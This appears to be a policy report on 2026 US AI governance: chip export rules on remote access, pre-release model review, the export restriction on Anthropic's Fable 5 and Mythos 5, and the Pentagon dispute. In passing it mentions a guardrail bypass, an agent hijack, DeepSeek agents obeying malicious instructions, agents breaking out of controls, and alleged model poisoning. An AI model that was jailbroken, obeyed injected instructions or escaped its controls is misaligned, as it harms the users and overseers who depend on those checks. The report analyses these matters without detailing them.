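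By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs on these terms to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Tencent had approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. The Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

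Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing itself had been blocking imports. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Beijing loosened the block in August and the two companies took deliveries, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although its licences remained valid.

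### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its replacement for the Diffusion Rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. The rule refers to AI throughout as "super intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.

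A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, if a Malaysian data centre with 5,000 H100s rents 700 of them to a Chinese firm, it provides about 11 million TPP and the new control does not apply. If it rents out 800, it provides nearly 12.7 million and its suppliers need licences. They still need licences if the 800 are split between two sites but a network lets them work as one pool.

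BIS also tried to block the obvious ways around the rule:

- A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips needs a licence at that point, so the control reaches hardware that is already installed.
- Renting through a middleman counts. So does renting to a non-Chinese company that is training models for a Chinese one.
- A supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips will serve restricted customers.
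- Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not free them from the control.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", which BIS has not described. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS also has not given the criteria for its case-by-case decisions or explained what happens to a centre that applies in time but gets no answer.

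One large exemption covers computing power that a data centre uses exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a customer sees next. The data centre needs no licence for this computing power, provided it files a report. BIS exempts these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same security threat. But the same chip can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and an inspector would need access to the data centre's logs to know how it was used.

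Other parts of the rule deal with physical diversion. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Exports to about 40 countries already faced such a requirement. Chip factories also lost some ways to show that a customer's design was not a restricted AI chip. Citing the Financial Times, ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to several Chinese firms, including the phone maker Xiaomi. The rule can also hurt designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli firms that BIS has not already approved (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

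The rule finally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its country tiers and its control on model weights (code 4E091). The United States now regulates the remote use of chips abroad more strictly than ever, but has no standing licence requirement for the weights trained on those chips.

### Was renting ever legal?

BIS says the rule is partly a clarification. In its view, the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a data centre that a Chinese company used remotely for more than half its computing power, and it advises companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves.

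That is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable. A company challenging the rule in court, or facing a penalty for what it did in 2024, would probably begin with this apparent inconsistency.

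The drafters tried to stay within the existing statute. Formally, the rule controls the transfer of a chip to a particular end use, which is a familiar kind of export control, and the service appears only as that end use. In practice, the rule controls access and customers, which makes the data centre operator responsible for much of the checking.

### Who wanted the rule, and who will enforce it

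The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It was unusual for a Commerce Department bureau to announce that other parts of the government had written its rule.

Treasury and Commerce had disagreed over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether it broke export law. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that chips were leaking to China and said that several officials had long wanted restrictions on Megaspeed, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent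 Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. He later played down any difference with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a board investigation into his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal added urgency to a slow argument between departments, and the rule came out within days. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump pressed for it. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its export compliance. Congress is also still investigating. ChinaTalk considers it "up in the air" whether Commerce will now enforce a rule it did not write against the customers of a company whose chief executive has the president's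 support.

Enforcement could be easier than it sounds, because officials would have few sites to inspect. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that the research group Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The exemption for recommender systems is the bigger worry, because the company that runs the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts without checking ByteDance's claim that it is only ranking videos, the rule will lose much of its effect.

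Some companies acted before the government did. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after officials expressed concern. Nvidia told its partners abroad that 51% of their customers' business must be non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Both companies seem to have acted out of caution, but they also had good reason to fear what the government would do next.

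### Does denial work?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits what Chinese developers can do, and that China cannot make enough chips of its own. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei's output was several times higher and that memory was the bottleneck. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours the controls, estimated that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and a smaller share after that. Even if the true share was three times his estimate, China would have been far short of Nvidia's total.

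Nvidia argues that the controls are counterproductive. It earned $17.1 billion in China in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that its share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen from 95% to zero, and that the money now goes to Huawei, which uses it to develop better chips. Chinese developers are also learning to write software for Huawei's chips, so Nvidia could eventually lose customers in other countries.

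The part of this argument about Nvidia's research budget is weak, because Nvidia had record revenue of $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025, when it sold almost no H20s. The part about Huawei is better, but it depends on more demand producing more Chinese chips. While factories and memory supply limit production, extra orders mostly raise Huawei's prices. The resulting profits can pay for new factories later, so the argument gets stronger the longer the controls last.

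Beijing's behaviour weakens Nvidia's case further. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, China's government held its companies back from buying them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, which he linked to its efforts to develop its own chips. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. If Beijing is determined to guarantee Huawei a market, American sales cannot take that market away. Chinese companies were interested in the H200 despite the lack of orders. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of them for data centres in Southeast Asia, where Beijing's import block does not apply, and BIS returned the applications without action.

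Smuggling is also evidence of demand. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to a New York Times investigation cited by ChinaTalk, Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, supplied data centres with more than $5 billion of US technology. Downing put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300s at $2.8 million and rising. Many chips get past the controls, but buyers wouldn't pay such prices if the controls had no effect.

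ChinaTalk has modeled the effect of the November rule. In its model, remote access provides about a fifth of China's computing power. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. For every ten percentage points of this rented power that the rule stops, China's frontier computing power would be a little over a month behind where it would otherwise have been by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and the delay in what Chinese models can do is probably shorter than the delay in computing power.

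The H200 licences could undo most of this. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May amount to nearly three-quarters of the rented pool. If Beijing dropped its objections and Nvidia resumed shipping, Chinese companies could install at home much of what they had lost abroad. Bessent nevertheless said he expected no change in H200 policy, which leaves the administration relying on China not to buy the chips that BIS has approved.

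That may also explain why, as ChinaTalk suggests, Xi Jinping might not mind the November rule. The rule pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips, as Beijing has already been doing. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and, by Bessent's account, still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

The United States relaxed its controls in 2025, even though Chinese buyers could not get comparable chips elsewhere, at least not in quantity. This only partly fits the expectation that a country restricting exports on its own will relax when the buyers it refuses can find other suppliers. Nvidia's lobbying and the US need for rare-earth magnets seem to explain the change better, which suggests that a single powerful seller can weaken a control even when buyers have few alternatives abroad.

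### Allies and customers

The United States can control Nvidia's chips largely by itself, but it needs help controlling chipmaking machines because the Netherlands and Japan produce some of the most important ones. Both countries tightened their licensing in 2023 after American pressure. The Dutch firm ASML has never shipped its most advanced lithography machines to China. That restriction has lasted, even as the United States tightened and loosened its rules on finished chips, because it involved few suppliers and their governments agreed to it.

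Such controls would usually have spread through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia reportedly blocked the new entries. The European Union had long copied its dual-use list from Wassenaar and the other multilateral regimes, but in September 2025 the European Commission added items that Wassenaar had not adopted, including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. It made more such entries in 2026. This gave EU members one list in place of several national ones, though each government still decides which exports to license. The list does not target particular countries, so a Dutch exporter needs a licence to send a listed machine to either China or Brazil, but the Dutch government can treat the two applications differently.

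The allies increasingly agree on which items to watch, but much less on which customers to refuse. None of them has written an equivalent of the remote access rule, though the American rule applies to their data centres if the chips come under American jurisdiction.

Another part of the US government is trying to increase AI exports. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The reasoning, like Lutnick's on the H20, is that countries that build on American technology will not build on China's.

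The programme needs buyers in the middle of the world market, in countries such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, where the November rule has just added a licence requirement and a duty to investigate customers. A local data centre company there must now wait for BIS to approve a licence, while an American cloud company operating there can import the same chips and file a monthly report. The United Arab Emirates got better terms: most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them. Governments that complained about the Diffusion Rule's tiers may see this arrangement as similar. Malaysian or Brazilian officials who dislike it can't yet buy many comparable chips from Huawei, but the longer Washington takes to decide on licences, the more reason they have to try.

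## US review of models before release, and the June 2026 restriction on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model, but a government can only learn what a finished model can do if someone tests it, preferably before release. Britain and the United States both announced public bodies to do this testing in November 2023. Neither body could stop a release, and both depended on companies for access to their models.

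### Two institutes change their names

Britain's AI Safety Institute hired researchers from companies and universities to look for dangerous capabilities in AI models, such as the ability to help with hacking or biological weapons. The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also wrote guidance on testing. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings.

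In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British body became the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would still examine American models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but Lutnick also told it to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

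The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined the same two jobs. The government's summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, begins by saying that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan nevertheless directed CAISI to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks, and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in Chinese models.

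CAISI's technical work continued for a while. In 2025 its researchers found a way to take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. In September CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. The finding is useful and may well be right, but Lutnick presented it as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Readers would trust the comparison more if it had come from a body with no stake in American sales.

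By late 2026 CAISI was struggling. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A fuller version of the same Associated Press story, Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director who arrived in April left within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

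The move towards the White House had been coming for some time. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center about six months before October. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear the White House will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money, which it needs.

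The public no longer learns how developers' models performed, but CAISSI still gives developers advice. On 16 October it joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their controls during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the practices as the first government guidance of its kind.

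The American center's problems probably had more to do with its promotional job and lack of stable leadership than with the security framing, though two institutes are too few to settle the question. Britain made the same change four months earlier, and its institute kept its funding and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The American center's funding stayed at up to $10 million, as in 2024, while the models and the number of things to test for grew.

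### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, and to the US government. The model had reportedly found weaknesses that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026).

That analysis and some other accounts call the April model Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 is a later model that was restricted in June. Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 with extra guardrails to make it suitable for the public.

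Anthropic held Mythos Preview back although no law required it to, and decided by itself which partner companies could repair their software first. Mosk's study suggests that this worked reasonably well for the chosen companies, but governments were unlikely to leave such a decision to one firm for long.

### The order Trump signed at the second attempt

On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an executive order on reviewing frontier models in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Magnolia Tribune,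 *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, 2026).

The fear of losing a race delayed the order, but he signed a version in private twelve days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls that version scaled back, while Lennett calls the two texts nearly identical.

The review is supposed to work as follows:

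1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before going further with the release.
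4. The government and the developer can give selected partners early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can protect themselves.

The last step looks much like Glasswing with the government as an intermediary. Most news reports describe the 30 days as the period before public release, but Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) describes them as the period before other partners get access. On that reading, the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

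Before the May draft, some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves American medicines. The order does not authorise any such mandatory licence or preclearance, so a developer can decline the review or release a model that did badly in it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order still sets up a substantial review system, which a future president or Congress could make compulsory.

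The order also moved the centre of testing to the NSA, which makes the decisions using classified measures. NIST is only one of the bodies consulted. This makes some sense for cyber operations, which the NSA knows better than anyone in the Commerce Department, but less for the main federal review of frontier models. The new benchmark does not measure risks from biological weapons or from models that evade human control, both of which were also covered by the order Trump revoked in 2025.

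### Eighteen days in June

In June Anthropic's chief executive published an open letter asking for more government regulation to block unsafe releases of powerful models. Shortly afterwards the company released Fable 5 to the public. The company had given the government a preview and worked with it on the risks, so it had roughly followed the new order's requests to developers.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell American users from everyone else, so it shut both models down worldwide.

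The government had acted on a trusted partner's report that someone could bypass Fable 5's guardrails and reach the capabilities of Mythos. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that sells Anthropic's models but also develops its own. Anthropic said that the bypasses were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

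Anthropic's reply only partly answers the concern. Testers find ways around the guardrails of nearly every model, so a bypass alone is a poor reason to single one out. But a bypass is more dangerous if the model is much better than its competitors at breaking into computers, as Fable 5 may have been without its guardrails. Anthropic's argument works only if other models could have done comparable damage, or if the bypass unlocked little of what Mythos 5 could do. The government had the stronger argument in principle, but it published no test results to support it.

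On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. On 30 June it withdrew the restriction on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is odd because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any preclearance.

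In return, the government got changes to the product. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before their return. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it used that data to sort its customers, it could comply with another such letter without cutting off Americans. That would make the next letter less harmful to the company and easier for officials to send.

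### The case for the letter

The best argument for the letter is that nothing else would have been fast enough. If a bypass gave anyone with an account the abilities of a model that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release, each day of delay gave criminals and foreign agencies another day to use it. A public rule takes months, and an announcement explaining the problem would have shown attackers where to look. A letter to one company could be specific without alerting them.

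Officials had few other powers. The June order was voluntary, and Congress had passed no law that allowed an agency to suspend a dangerous model, so officials who believed the report could either use export controls or ask the company to cooperate. The restriction also ended after 18 days, sooner than most licensing disputes, once the company had dealt with the problem to the officials' satisfaction.

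These are good arguments for having an emergency power, but weaker ones for using this one, because export controls apply to foreigners and the danger did not depend on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a hospital's security team in Toronto lost the model. The letter protected the public from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written.

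### The case against it

Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Amazon's report gave Commerce an unrelated reason to act, and the dispute doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of spite. But without a published standard, outsiders couldn't check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way. An emergency power also has to look fair to the company's competitors, because they are deciding whether to report their own problems.

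Anthropic's cooperation makes this worse. In the two-firm game, a penalty encourages care if it falls on firms that moved fast. Anthropic had previewed the model and worked with officials on its risks, but then lost its whole market for that model for more than two weeks. The June episode gives other developers some reason to cooperate more, to avoid surprises, but also some reason to think that early access mostly gives the government something to object to.

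Foreign customers lost access without warning and through no fault of their own. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the directive, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access seriously affected its business. Mondaq concludes that companies abroad may suddenly lose American models because the US government changes its policy. Within a multinational firm, a team in New York may also be unable to share a tool with colleagues in London. The United States is meanwhile trying to persuade allies to build on American chips and models, and a sudden shutdown makes suppliers who can't cut off access more attractive.

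The legal basis was also weak, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long ago advised that remote access to software is not an export. Foreign users of Fable 5 received only its answers, never its weights. BIS could reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as working instructions for breaking into a system. That argument might support a ban on particular outputs, but it would be hard to use it to justify banning a foreigner from asking the model to edit a contract.

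Courts may never decide the point. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual statute for challenging agency decisions, so a plaintiff has to argue that the bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as some researchers argued against encryption licensing in the 1990s. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, so it can also argue that Legion's case is moot. Legion can reply that officials could send another letter at any time and withdraw it before a judge rules. Anthropic had the best claim to challenge the letter but chose to negotiate. That was probably sensible for a company that wanted the restriction lifted, but it left the legal question open.

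On balance, there was a reasonable case for acting quickly but a weak one for this form of restriction. A temporary suspension for all users, with written reasons and prompt review by a judge, would have dealt with the bypass just as fast.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

In June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI complied but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It released the model more widely on 9 July, after working closely with the government. On 21 July Google said it had also given officials early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

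Within two months of the order, three competing developers had let the government see models in advance, which looks like the beginning of a shared standard. It is hard to say how voluntary the later reviews were, because after 12 June every developer knew what the government could do to a company that displeased it. A threat can still produce a shared standard, as long as firms know what they have to do to avoid punishment.

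They were supposed to learn this from the framework that the order required. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to go over it. Forlini's sources described the text at that meeting as a draft. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

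Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train their models to pass, and attackers who knew them could learn what the NSA worries about. But a government can keep its questions secret and still publish which models it will test, how long testing will take and what happens if a model fails. Chris McGuire, who supports chip controls, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

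Secrecy also makes the framework less effective at preventing a race. A firm that has seen the text knows what the government expects, but it can't tell whether a rival took the full 30 days or what officials let the rival do afterwards. A start-up that missed the meeting, or a foreign developer, may know none of this. Publishing a list of completed reviews would give firms much of the assurance they lack without revealing anyone's weaknesses.

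### The control on model weights

When the government restricted models by letter and request, it already had a published control on model weights in the Diffusion Rule. It removed that control in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security as saying the rule "has never been enforced".

The old rule was in some ways narrower than the June letter, because it covered only the model file. Anthropic would have needed a licence to place a copy of a covered model in a foreign data centre, but a customer in Paris could have kept using a copy in Virginia. The June letter cut off that customer's access. The government gave up the old rule, which was publicly defined, after using a broader control that was not.

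There were decent reasons to drop the weights rule besides the allies' complaints about its tiers. It did not restrict published weights, and companies already have their own reasons to guard weights that are very expensive to produce. But its removal leaves the letter as the most obvious tool for the next emergency, and BIS seems to favor it. WilmerHale notes that the November rule also adds an "is informed" provision, this time for chips.

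### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to replace all this with a statute. The most developed House proposal began in June as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the proposal as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the revoked 2023 order.

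The bill would require these developers to report incidents, assess safety continuously and submit to independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give an action like the one in June a much firmer basis. The power would apply regardless of users' nationality and would cover models used only by the developer's own staff. It would also require a finding that Commerce did not have to make about Fable 5, and perhaps could not have made, because a bypass that helps hackers is not necessarily catastrophic.

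A Senate draft in September went in the same direction, proposing to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that NIST lead a process to test and verify models, which would return some of the work to the standards agency. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

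Much of the bargaining is over state laws. Technology companies are willing to discuss federal duties partly because a federal law could free them from dozens of different state ones. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November offered them less, because it would let states keep laws that are stricter than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She also wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

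She may be able to, because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. To pass a law, they will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Not all Republican state politicians side with the industry. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator with his own safety bill, objects to the three-year override because three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). When he spoke on 1 December, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

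## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over whether a company may restrict how the government uses its model, while Congress debated when the government may block a model's release. Anthropic sold Claude to the military on condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both conditions. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the government designated the company a "supply chain risk".

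### From supplier to security risk

AI companies had been moving into defence work for two years. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and that December it began working on drone defence with the weapons maker Anduril. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest history of the relationship. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025, and Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance. The military's terms were looser than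 the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two bans in those terms were only contractual promises, and Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, so it would probably not have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged draft language for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, so the Pentagon could no longer make an exception for Anthropic without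 breaking its own rule.

Relations got worse after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials wondered whether they could still rely on Claude in combat. Amodei told them the company had no objection to that use.

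Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a security risk and essential to the military.

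Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

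### What the designation does

Hegseth used two statutes, which differ in a few words that later decided the lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
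| Latest ruling | Struck down, August 2026 | Upheld, September 2026 |

Congress passed the older provision because it feared that enemies could attack military networks through parts bought on a global market. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The provision lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems without the hearing that a contractor normally gets before the government bars it. To do so, he must find that no milder measure is reasonably available and explain that finding to Congress.

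The government's lawyers later conceded that neither the law behind the label nor any other law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. It could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had dropped that claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government argued instead that the company might poison a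 future version. Lin found no evidence for this and noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. She held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the newer statute by 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever the company's motives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds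 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Katsas's reading is hard to limit. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could also count as a supply chain risk, since it can deny the government access. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could now threaten any of them with the same label.

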